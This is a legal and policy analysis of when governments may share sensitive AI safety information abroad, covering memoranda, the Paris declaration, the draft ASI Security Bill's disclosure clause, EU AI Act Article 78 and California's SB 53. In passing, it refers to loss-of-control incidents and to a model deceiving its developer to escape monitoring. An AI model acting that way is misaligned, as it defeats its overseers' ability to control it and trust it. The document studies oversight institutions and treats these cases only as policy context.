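# Sharing sensitive AI safety information with foreign governments and international bodies: powers, tests and limits

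## The information governments hold about dangerous AI and why they share it

Governments learn things about advanced artificial intelligence that the public does not know. A government testing team may find that a new model can break into computer networks without human help. A company may report that it lost control of a system for several hours, or an employee may report it if the company does not. Non-public information about dangerous AI capabilities, incidents or development is *sensitive AI safety information* if releasing it could cause harm.

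Other governments can often use what one government knows about dangerous AI, because the same models run in many countries. A government makes a *disclosure* when it deliberately gives such information to a foreign government or an international body. If the recipient then passes the information to anyone else, that is *onward disclosure*, and the first government may have little control over it.

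An official considering a disclosure has to settle whether the law allows it, whether less information would be enough, whose personal data are in the file, whether the company or ally that supplied the material agrees, how well the recipient keeps secrets, and what the recipient may pass on. Hardly any law addresses these questions specifically for AI, and the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in September 2026, is only a private member's bill. Most of the rules come from intelligence, policing, finance, nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons control and public health, where governments have exchanged confidential and dangerous material for decades.

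### How governments find out

The most distinctive source of this information is testing. An *AI security institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI calls itself the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Much of its work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which its staff examine a model before the developer releases it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The paper also points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depends on the developers' goodwill. A US request interrupted British testing for 17 days in autumn 2026, which showed that access also depends on the goodwill of the US government.

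The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It may have changed its name again. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* named a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner, which appears to be the same body.

Companies also report to governments directly. In Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in which the developers committed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. Companies choose what to include in such reports. Where a statute lets officials enter premises or demand records, they can also obtain information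 that companies would not volunteer, such as a data-centre operator's list of who rents its computing power.

Whistleblowers can also give governments some of the missing information, such as what happened inside a laboratory during training, long before there is a product to test. The governments that signed in Paris promised secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds, without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

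Intelligence is the main way to learn about a laboratory in a country that does not cooperate. The *Five Eyes* is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026, the heads of the five countries' top cyber and security agencies signed a three-page public statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day (The Daily Aus, *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*). They expected these models to transform both attack and defence in computer security. In their view, models able to cause serious cyber harm were only months from public release: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*).

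The five agencies published their agreed conclusion in a three-page document so that companies and other organisations could prepare. Any secret reporting behind it was presumably shared through closed channels. Governments sharing intelligence have long separated conclusions from the evidence for them, and the technique works for AI too.

### An invented file

These sources yield very different material, and a general question such as "should governments share AI safety information?" hides the differences. To illustrate them, suppose an official has a file with five items. The file and its numbers are invented.

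- (A) A conclusion that a certain model has reached a dangerous capability.
- (B) The test tasks and methods behind that conclusion.
- (C) A computing provider's register of 4,000 customers, 3 of them relevant.
- (D) A statement by a whistleblower who works in a team of 12.
- (E) An allied intelligence service's report on a foreign laboratory.

Item A is what a foreign government most needs to act, and it fits into a sentence or two. Item B would let foreign experts check item A for themselves, but anyone who wants the dangerous capability could use it as instructions. The register in item C holds 3,997 entries about customers who have nothing to do with the matter. Removing the whistleblower's name from item D would do little to hide their identity, because anyone who knows the team could narrow the source to 12 people. Item E came from another state, which trusted this government with it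 and may not want anyone else to see it.

### What the present channels promise

Governments could send each other parts of such a file under several agreements. The number of these agreements has grown since 2024, but their wording commits governments to less than the announcements suggest.

The first was the memorandum of understanding that the UK and the US signed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its main points. The two countries' AI safety institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and share information "across the breadth of their activities". They will share this information in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and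 UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the exchange in stronger terms, saying that the two countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models and systems.

The qualification at the end of the memorandum's promise probably matters more than the promise itself. An institute that gets early access to a model on a company's terms may have agreed to keep the results confidential, and the memorandum does not override such agreements or national secrecy law. It would therefore have given an official who wanted to send item A to Washington in 2024 a reason to do so, but the official would still have needed permission from another source.

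The UK and Australia signed a similar memorandum on 25 May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries "aim to" share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks and on how best to test AI systems, do joint research, and support the international network of institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds research findings and possible staff exchanges, and says the institutes will together track the use of AI in cyberattacks. Australia was still setting up its institute, so the UK had much more to share than to receive.

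Neither the British summary of the American memorandum nor the official overview of the Australian one states whether the text is binding. "Intend to" and "aim to" are the usual language of non-binding documents, and in British practice a memorandum of understanding ordinarily records a political commitment rather than a legal duty. A comparable text from March 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), expressly provides that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The two countries will settle disputes by consultation, never in court, and either can leave with six months' notice.

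The same memorandum has clauses on information that bear directly on the invented file:

- It does not authorise the sharing of material to which either government has given a security classification.
- The two departments do not intend it to cover information about identifiable individuals. If an activity does lead to such sharing, each follows its own privacy law, which may require a separate written agreement.
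- Each side is expected to treat what it receives as confidential, subject to its own laws and policies. A recipient that intends to disclose the material will "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the sender and will tell the new recipient that the material is confidential.
- The two sides may make separate arrangements for particular exchanges.

Between these two governments, an official could use the memorandum to share item A if nobody had classified it, and perhaps item B. The memorandum doesn't cover the whistleblower's statement, or the customer register wherever it names people. Item E is almost certainly classified, which would also exclude it. The memorandum is a sensible basis for cooperation between researchers, but it excludes most of the content that makes AI safety information sensitive.

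The partnership that the UK and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 comes closer to dealing with sensitive information. It covers security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation, the last of which includes regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and a plan to explore coordinated evaluations. On information sharing, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two governments will improve their arrangements, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". This news announcement does not address legal status, but it does acknowledge that some AI information belongs in the intelligence system, with its secure networks, vetted staff and habits of secrecy, and not in correspondence between research institutes. A month later, in the Cabinet Office's looser *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial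 Intelligence*, ministers committed only to "explore" collaboration, which could include exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems.

Beyond these bilateral arrangements, there is a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China is not a member. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that participants at the network's first meeting in 2024 committed to share research findings, the results of domestic evaluations, approaches to interpreting tests, and technical tools, all "as appropriate". Members could probably use that qualifier to justify any refusal to share.

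The network has since moved further from handling secret information. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote two months after the meeting that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the network's discussions. The network is still useful, because agreeing on how to measure a dangerous capability makes every later warning easier to understand, but one would not expect a member to share item E there.

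The Paris declaration is the newest multilateral text and the only one of these to deal with incidents at any length. Its signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information, including between governments, on serious cyber and AI control incidents and other signs that serious harm may follow. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but have not yet agreed to create one. They did agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository.

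The declaration does not bind its signatories either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that such promises have not worked before without regulators to follow up. The missing signatories may be a bigger weakness. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, so the declaration leaves out the governments of the two countries that lead in building frontier models.

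In all these texts, governments promise less as the information gets more dangerous. They will publish harmless findings and readily discuss methods and standards. For sensitive reporting they refer to "appropriate" channels, and for incidents they will explore whether a mechanism is worth having. None of the published texts obliges a government to disclose anything. Timidity could explain this, but governments also have good reasons for it.

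### Reasons for sharing and reasons against

One reason to share findings about dangerous capabilities is that these capabilities spread to other models. AISI compared closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the recent gap holds, criminals anywhere will be able to download a model with the capabilities of today's closed models in about half a year, and a foreign government that is told about a dangerous capability now can use that time to prepare. A government that keeps the finding to itself gains little by doing so and leaves its allies' hospitals and banks exposed.

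Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, adds three benefits from the point of view of the British and American institutes. The first is consensus. If institutes agree on how to test models and what counts as safe, companies do not have to satisfy ten different sets of expectations and have less reason to move to the country with the loosest requirements. The second is trust. Countries that host the leading developers know more than the rest, and by being open they show that they take the responsibility seriously, which could make deeper cooperation possible if it becomes necessary. The third is capacity. Institutes are small, and they can avoid repeating each other's work by sharing tools and early results.

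Practitioners in the neighbouring field of AI security seem to agree that information sharing is valuable. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, held an expert workshop, and had the participants rank possible priorities. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind cheaper projects such as a public library of security tools and playbooks for responding to incidents. The gap is believable, because trusted systems for exchanging secrets are slow and expensive to build. But only a little over 20 people took part, and they were ranking exchanges among AI laboratories, the wider industry and government. We don't know how they would have ranked exchanges between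 states.

Thurnherr is also the fullest source for the arguments against sharing. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If the leak includes model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, a rival state could catch up with years of someone else's work, and criminals could run the model without safeguards. To test whether a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator has to try to get the model to do it, so a good description of the test is also advice on misuse. A rival can learn even from bare results which lines of research are productive. Research that makes a system safer often also makes it more reliable, so governments cannot simply share "safety" work and withhold "capability" work.

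The other worry is that companies may stop giving an institute their trade secrets if it passes them around, and an institute that cannot compel disclosure may not even know what to ask for. Thurnherr also mentions some smaller drawbacks: the time it takes to prepare material for sharing, the danger that all institutes adopt the same research methods and therefore make the same mistakes, and the difficulty of changing a strategy once several partners have built on it.

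Thurnherr supports the leak argument by reasoning and gives no example of an institute whose disclosures leaked. The argument also has more to do with how much is shared, and in what detail, than with whether anything is shared at all. It counts heavily against sending item B to ten governments but very little against sending item A to one. The argument about companies looks stronger because AISI depends on voluntary access, but Thurnherr concedes that it would lose force if institutes gained the legal power to compel companies to share information. Until then, a British official who discloses a developer's test results without asking the developer risks AISI's access to that developer's next model.

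### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr turned these considerations into a procedure for deciding what the UK and US institutes should share with the international network. The institute first asks whether sharing the information can be expected to bring some benefit, such as more trust, capacity or consensus. If so, it asks two more questions about the information.

1. Does it include sensitive proprietary information, such as a company's trade secrets?
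2. If it leaked, could it advance capability research or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it keeps the information out of the network for now, though it might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case, according to domestic priorities. Thurnherr sorts 14 kinds of information into these three tiers.

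| Tier | Kinds of information | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Institutional lessons and strategy; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation infrastructure, such as AISI's testing software Inspect; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network |
| "Gray area" | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; results of pre-deployment tests, shared after release; results of post-deployment tests; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods | Decide case by case |
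| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at private companies; results of pre-deployment tests, shared before release; access to unreleased models; proprietary model information, such as weights, datasets and algorithmic secrets | Keep from the network; perhaps share bilaterally |

The first tier holds little sensitive information. Agreeing on a definition of "incident", for example, reveals no secrets and would make a later reporting system easier to build. In the middle tier, sensitivity depends heavily on the level of detail. A one-line result may be harmless even when the full report would offend the developer or help an attacker. The top tier contains the information that would most damage a company or a country if it leaked. Thurnherr gives the example of a detailed report on a break-in at an AI company, which could show other attackers where the weak points are, and notes that a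 less detailed version might still be suitable to share.

This works well as a first classification, and it explains why the official texts describe the top row of the table in detail and the bottom row only vaguely. However, it is harder to apply to the invented file.

Item A, the conclusion that a model has reached a dangerous capability, belongs in the gray area once the developer has released the model, but before release it is high-trust information and stays out of the network. Thurnherr reasons soundly that an early result is worth more to competitors and that disclosing it angers the developer more. But a warning is also most useful before release, while there is still time to act on it. The problem has grown since she wrote: AISI observed in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. An official who followed the table mechanically would withhold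 item A most strictly when other governments had most to gain from it. The way out is the bilateral exception, which governments may have to use for most sharing of item A.

Item B falls in the gray area because it is a detailed evaluation method. That placement seems right for a test of ordinary reliability. But for a test of a dangerous capability, the answer to the second question seems to be a clear yes, which would move B up a tier. Thurnherr anticipates this sort of problem and recommends splitting her categories into finer ones.

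The remaining three items are not in the table. Item C, the customer register, is presumably a trade secret of the computing provider, so the first question would rule out sharing any of its 4,000 entries, including the 3 that a foreign government might urgently need. If item D, the whistleblower's statement, contains no trade secret and nothing useful for building a model, both answers are no and the default is to share it, even though doing so might end someone's career. For item E, the contents may matter less than where the report came from. The ally who wrote it may have reasons for secrecy that the official holding the file doesn't know about, such as a source inside the laboratory.

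## Finding a legal power to disclose

Before sending any part of the file abroad, an official has to know what makes the disclosure lawful. Sometimes the ordinary powers of government are enough. Otherwise the official needs a *legal gateway*, a legal provision that permits a disclosure another rule would forbid. Whether the official needs one depends more on how the government got the information than on how dangerous it is.

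### When ministers need no gateway

British ministers do not need an Act of Parliament to conduct foreign relations. They do so under the royal prerogative, which is what remains of the monarch's own powers. At common law, their departments can also do most things a private person can, including talking to foreign officials. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. If its staff conclude that a model has become dangerous (item A), a minister can allow them to tell another government, unless some other rule forbids it.

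Several rules might:

- An Act may prohibit the disclosure, sometimes with a prison sentence for officials who break the rule.
- Anyone who receives information in confidence owes a duty to protect it, even without a contract. Consent ends the duty, and a strong enough public interest can override it.
- A contract, such as a testing agreement between AISI and a developer, may restrict what the government can pass on.
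- Data protection law and the right to private life protect people whose details are in the file.

Regulators have less freedom than departments. A body that Parliament created by statute, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, has only the powers in its legislation, so it needs a power that covers the disclosure, even if no rule forbids disclosure.

Governments also have little freedom to disclose information they compelled someone to hand over. The leading British case is the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Ingenious Media v HMRC*. A senior tax official had told two journalists, off the record, about a businessman's tax avoidance schemes. The law allowed the tax authority to disclose information for the purposes of its functions, and the authority argued that good relations with the press helped it collect tax. The court rejected this argument because taxpayers would have little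 protection if officials could disclose whatever they thought might be useful. An official who gave a foreign government a company's records mainly to maintain good relations would have much the same problem.

Ministers cannot use the prerogative to get around a statutory bar. The House of Lords held in *De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920) that where Parliament has regulated a subject, the Crown has to follow the statute. A non-binding memorandum cannot lift a bar either, though it can set out who talks to whom and over which network once a disclosure is lawful.

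For the invented file, the official should ask where each item came from. Executive power is probably enough to disclose item A and any test methods in item B that AISI wrote itself, subject to its agreement with the developer. If the computing provider volunteered the customer register (item C), the duty of confidence and data protection law apply. If an inspector demanded the register, the official needs a gateway in the Act that the inspector used, or in another Act that covers the same information. The whistleblower's statement (item D) raises questions of confidence and privacy even if no statute mentions it.

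The allied report (item E) is already in the intelligence system, which has its own gateways. The Security Service Act 1989 and the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allow the UK's intelligence agencies to disclose information where their functions require it. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 also lets anyone give the agencies information for those functions, and doing so breaches no duty of confidence. Despite the Act's title, the section isn't limited to terrorism. AISI could therefore give item A to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ could pass it to a Five Eyes partner if its national security functions required that. This might be lawful without the developer's consent, but AISI could still lose the developer's cooperation.

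### The disclosure clause in the ASI Security Bill

Unlike the powers above, one in the ASI Security Bill was written with AI in mind. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the UK, restrict the computing power and capabilities that might lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, called superintelligence "an international security problem demanding an international solution" when he announced it in PoliticsHome.

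ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is very unlikely to become law, but its disclosure clause is worth reading closely because anyone who drafts a serious gateway for AI will have to make the same choices. The wording and clause numbers below come from the May 2026 draft.

Clause 35 requires the Secretary of State, whom the draft defines as the Home Secretary, to lay an annual report on international ASI risks before Parliament. The report may also have a restricted annex for material too sensitive to publish. Under clause 35(4), the minister "may" disclose information in the report or annex if they consider that this "would materially contribute to the reduction of risks arising from ASI systems".

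"May" gives the minister a power, not a duty, so no foreign government could demand anything under the clause. "Considers" leaves the judgement to the minister. A court could ask whether that judgement was rational, but would be slow to substitute its own. The minister must still think that disclosure *would* help, not just that it might.

The draft doesn't define "materially contribute". In negligence cases, English courts treat a contribution as material if it is more than negligible. If they applied that meaning here, the threshold would be low. Telling Canada about a dangerous model would easily meet it if Canada could use the warning to protect its networks. Sending the same warning to a country with no access to the model and no systems at risk might not meet it.

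The words "risks arising from ASI systems" may be a tighter limit. Clause 3 defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A model could be very good at breaking into computer networks and still fall far short of that definition. The draft calls such an ability a "precursor skill". Other clauses on international cooperation refer to risks from ASI systems *and* precursors, but clause 35(4) leaves out precursors.

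A minister could answer that early warning about precursors reduces the later risk from superintelligence, which is presumably what the drafters intended. This argument is weaker for ordinary dangers, such as criminals using a capable model against hospitals. As drafted, the gateway suits the catastrophe the bill is meant to prevent better than the incidents governments are more likely to face first.

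#### Who could receive the information

The clause lists the governments of the Five Eyes states, the government of any state, and any relevant international organisation. The Five Eyes entry has no legal effect because "any state" already covers those governments. At most, it suggests whom the drafters expected the minister to tell first. "Any state" also includes China and Russia, and the clause contains no list of approved countries and no requirement to assess a recipient before disclosure.

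This breadth is defensible because the laboratory that most needs stopping may be in a rival state, but it means that much depends on the safeguards.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers some recipients. It allows disclosure to a "government", and an independent foreign regulator may not be part of one. The European Union is not a state, so its AI Office would have to qualify as part of an international organisation. California is not a state in the international sense, although most of the leading American developers are based there. The draft does not define a "relevant" international organisation.

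#### The three safeguards

Clause 35(5) first requires disclosure to be "necessary and proportionate". Roughly, a disclosure is necessary if nothing less would achieve the aim. This makes the gateway much narrower than clause 35(4) alone would, since a disclosure can help reduce a risk without being necessary to reduce it. The clause does not specify the aim. The natural reading is that the aim is to reduce ASI risk, but the clause should state this.

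The next safeguard allows personal data to be shared "only where lawful and necessary". The word "lawful" adds little protection, because data protection law would apply anyway, but it stops anyone from arguing that clause 35(4) overrides that law.

Finally, the minister must require the recipient, "so far as practicable", not to pass the information on unless the purpose and protections are equivalent. This is the weakest of the three requirements. The UK cannot legislate for a foreign government, so the restriction has to be a promise in a treaty, a memorandum or a caveat (a written condition attached to the information). "So far as practicable" lets the minister disclose without such a promise if, for instance, there is no time to negotiate one. A recipient that makes the promise can still pass the information to a third country without asking the UK, as long as the purpose and protections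 are equivalent. The clause doesn't specify who judges equivalence, and in practice the recipient would.

The word "including" before the list means that other safeguards could apply, but the draft names none.

### Testing the clause against the rest of the bill

The power in clause 35(4) covers only information "contained in the report or annex". It matters only for the annex, because the minister has to lay the report before Parliament, which makes it public, and nobody needs a special power to send a foreign government a public document.

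The annex is part of an annual report, and the draft sets no deadline for the report that follows each 12-month period. If AISI found a dangerous capability in the first month of a period, the finding might not appear in a finished annex for another year. AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that criminals could probably download an equivalent model by then.

A minister who wanted to share the finding quickly might try to treat the annex as open to additions at any time, then add the finding and disclose it the same day. Clause 35 does not expressly prevent this, since it sets no date for completing the annex and does not require the minister to lay the annex before Parliament. But this is an awkward way to send a warning. And if the minister can add almost anything sensitive to the annex, limiting disclosure to what the annex contains gives little protection.

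#### Limits on using collected information

The bill would give the government a lot of new information. Clause 12(7) would require designated providers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, including how much each one uses and, where known, for what purpose, and the government could demand to see it. Item C in the invented file is one such register.

Clause 12(12) limits the use of this information to functions under the Act and to investigating or prosecuting offences under it. Clause 37 applies the same restriction to everything obtained under Parts 3 and 4 of the bill, which cover monitoring and enforcement. Neither clause mentions foreign governments.

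These clauses can probably be reconciled with clause 35(4). Writing the annual report is a function under the Act, and so, in the ordinary legal sense of the word, is using the power to disclose its contents. The minister could use the register to write the annex and then send the relevant part abroad. The opposing argument is that a company compelled to hand over its customer list should be able to rely on the restriction, and that Parliament should use clear words if it wants such information to leave the country. After *Ingenious Media*, a court would be unlikely to accept that "functions under this Act" covers every disclosure a minister finds helpful. It would probably allow disclosure of the 3 relevant entries if the safeguards in clause 35(5) were met, but not disclosure of all 4,000.

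The restriction also allows use for offences "under this Act", which does not include offences under French or Canadian law. So a British minister could send the three entries to reduce the risk from a dangerous project, but not simply to help a foreign prosecutor win a case.

#### Limits on disclosing test results

Clause 25 allows inspectors to enter premises and test an AI system. They can order the company not to watch the test or keep its detailed results, presumably so that the company cannot train its next model to pass. Under clause 25(7), the government may release only "high-level or aggregated conclusions" from which nobody could infer the test methods.

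There is no exception for allies. When a specific rule conflicts with a general one in the same Act, courts normally give effect to the specific rule, so putting the full results in the annex would not allow the minister to disclose them under clause 35(4). The two clauses are compatible only if the annex, or at least the part sent abroad, is limited to conclusions. The minister could therefore send item A but not item B.

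That outcome is reasonable for most recipients, but not all. A close ally with its own testing institute might want to check the finding before it acts, but would have to rely on the UK's account. The clause also covers only tests carried out during statutory inspections, not those AISI runs by agreement with developers. The government could therefore share more detail from a voluntary test, with the developer's consent, than from a compulsory one, which I doubt anyone intended.

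#### Plans to share without a power to share

Clause 34 would require the minister to prepare emergency plans within six months of the bill becoming law. The plans would cover what to do if, for example, someone in the UK or abroad seemed likely to develop an ASI system. Clause 34(2)(d) requires them to include arrangements for sharing information with the Five Eyes governments and with other states and organisations that the minister considers appropriate, but the clause does not expressly grant a power to share it.

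Clause 34 arguably implies a power to share, because a duty to arrange for sharing makes little sense if the sharing itself is unlawful. Courts accept implied powers that are reasonably incidental to express ones. However, clause 35 grants an express power with safeguards, and it would be odd if Parliament had created a wider power without safeguards by implication in the clause before. The duty in clause 34 is also to prepare, maintain and test the plans. Carrying them out is not clearly a "function under this Act", so clauses 12(12) and 37 might still bar the use of a customer register in an actual emergency.

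Executive power would fill part of the gap. A minister could still warn the US government about something that AISI or the intelligence agencies had learned outside the Act. The information that the bill was written to collect through registers and inspections would be harder to send.

So the clauses suit a slow, annual exchange of conclusions, but not an urgent exchange of evidence. This looks more like a drafting error than a policy. The draft has similar errors elsewhere. For example, clause 34 refers to section 36 for a definition that is in clause 35. A short amendment could fix most of the problem by extending clause 35(4) to any information that the minister holds for the purposes of the Act, at any time of year, and making the restrictions in clauses 12(12), 25(7) and 37 subject to it. More raw information could then go abroad, so the safeguard on onward disclosure would have to be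 stricter.

### What happened to the bill

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 through a Ten Minute Rule motion, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law, as UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) recorded. MPs often use the procedure with little more than a title and a statement of purpose, and have the full text printed later. ControlAI had released its own text the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

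The September text differed slightly from the May draft. The May definition of superintelligence referred to a system's "capabilities" to neutralise human authorities, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quoted it in September with "capability". The change has no obvious legal effect, but it shows that someone revised the text over the summer. The main elements that the two commentaries describe (the ban, the controls on precursors and the pursuit of an international agreement) are also in the May draft. Neither commentary discusses the disclosure clause, clause 35, so its wording may also have changed.

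On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

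The second reading, which is the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament listed the bill twelfth out of 28 private members' bills that day. The Commons usually has time to debate only the first few, and after that a single MP can stop a bill by objecting when the clerk reads out its title. The list does not show the outcome, but the bill had no government support and was almost certainly not debated. It is not on the list for 4 December, which includes 15 of the other bills from 13 November, though Sobel may have chosen a later date. British officials cannot use clause 35 and should not expect to.

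The government still relies on executive power. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He also called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and governments would hear about the risks. Ministers can offer expertise without new legislation. But if the agreement led to compulsory reporting in the UK, Parliament would have to decide whether the reports could go abroad.

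### The European Union's gateway

The EU already has a general gateway for confidential information about AI. Article 78 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, starts by requiring the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public or national security. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

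Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of non-EU countries "where necessary" and in accordance with international and trade agreements. They must first have concluded a bilateral or multilateral arrangement with the country in question that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

An EU official could use this gateway at any time, for any confidential information obtained under the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and Article 78 also covers those reports. If the register in item C had reached the Commission this way, the official would not have to copy it into an annual report first.

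The EU is stricter about recipients. Clause 35 would let a British minister write to any government and ask for a promise of confidentiality "so far as practicable". Article 78(5) requires a confidentiality arrangement to be in place before any confidential information is shared. This protects companies better and gives governments a reason to negotiate before a crisis. But it also means that confidential information cannot be shared under Article 78(5) with a country that has no arrangement, however urgent the warning.

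The word "regulatory" could also cause trouble. AISI and CAISI do not regulate anyone, so it is doubtful that either counts as a regulatory authority. If they do not, Article 78(5) doesn't cover the foreign bodies best able to understand a technical report about a dangerous model. The parties could send the material through a regulator or define the recipient broadly in the arrangement, but they would have to plan for this in advance.

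Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders. It creates no new power to do either, so an official would still have to find one elsewhere in EU or national law.

### California's list of recipients

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is much more limited. Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

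The Office of Emergency Services or the state's Attorney General may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They may do the same with reports from employees whom the Act protects as whistleblowers. When they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

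SB 53 lists four permitted recipients of the reports, and foreign governments are not among them. The Act doesn't expressly forbid sending them a report, but a state agency would struggle to argue that it could send one to a recipient not listed. Foreign governments cannot get the reports through California's public records law either, because SB 53 exempts those reports from it.

The omission matters because of where the companies are. If a developer in San Francisco lost control of a model that also ran in British hospitals, California might have the best official account of what happened. The British government would receive that account only if California chose to send it to the federal government and the federal government chose to pass it on. SB 53 has no rules for the second step. The developer could also tell the British government directly, which would probably be quicker in an emergency.

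From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Foreign governments can read it like anyone else. It may help them see trends, but it can't replace a timely report on a particular model.

California's caution has a constitutional reason, since foreign relations in the United States are mainly a federal matter. Even so, the legislature could have named the federal government as the channel for warning allies, or required that it be told about incidents with effects abroad, but did neither.

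### British gateways that already exist

British law has older disclosure gateways that might happen to cover AI information. The most developed is in Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which deals with information that public authorities obtain through competition and consumer protection work. For instance, the Competition and Markets Authority might obtain a register like item C while investigating a cloud provider for misleading its customers.

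The Act prohibits disclosure of such information while the person or business concerned still exists, and makes a breach a crime. It then lists exceptions. Section 243, as Parliament enacted it, allows a public authority to give information to an overseas public authority to help it investigate crimes, enforce certain laws in the civil courts, or decide whether to do so. The British authority has to consider whether:

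- the matter is serious enough to justify disclosure;
- the other country protects people adequately against self-incrimination;
- the other country protects personal data adequately;
- the two countries have arrangements for mutual assistance.

The authority may forbid the recipient to pass the information on without its agreement, and in any case the recipient must not use it for a different purpose. The section does not cover certain kinds of information, including some from market investigations. Parliament has since changed the rules on overseas disclosure, including through the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, so an official would have to use the current version.

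Section 244 also applies to every disclosure of this information, at home or abroad. The authority must consider the need to leave out, so far as practicable, information whose disclosure would be against the public interest, commercial information that could significantly harm a business, and private information that could significantly harm an individual. For the commercial and private information, it must also consider how far disclosure is necessary for the purpose. Clause 35 has no equivalent for companies, because its safeguards mention personal data but not trade secrets.

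For AI safety, the main limitation is the purpose of the disclosure. A foreign prosecutor investigating one of the three relevant customers might get that entry under section 243. A foreign health ministry trying to protect its hospitals would not, because it isn't investigating anyone. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom a comparable power to disclose information to listed overseas regulators, again for their regulatory work or for criminal cases.

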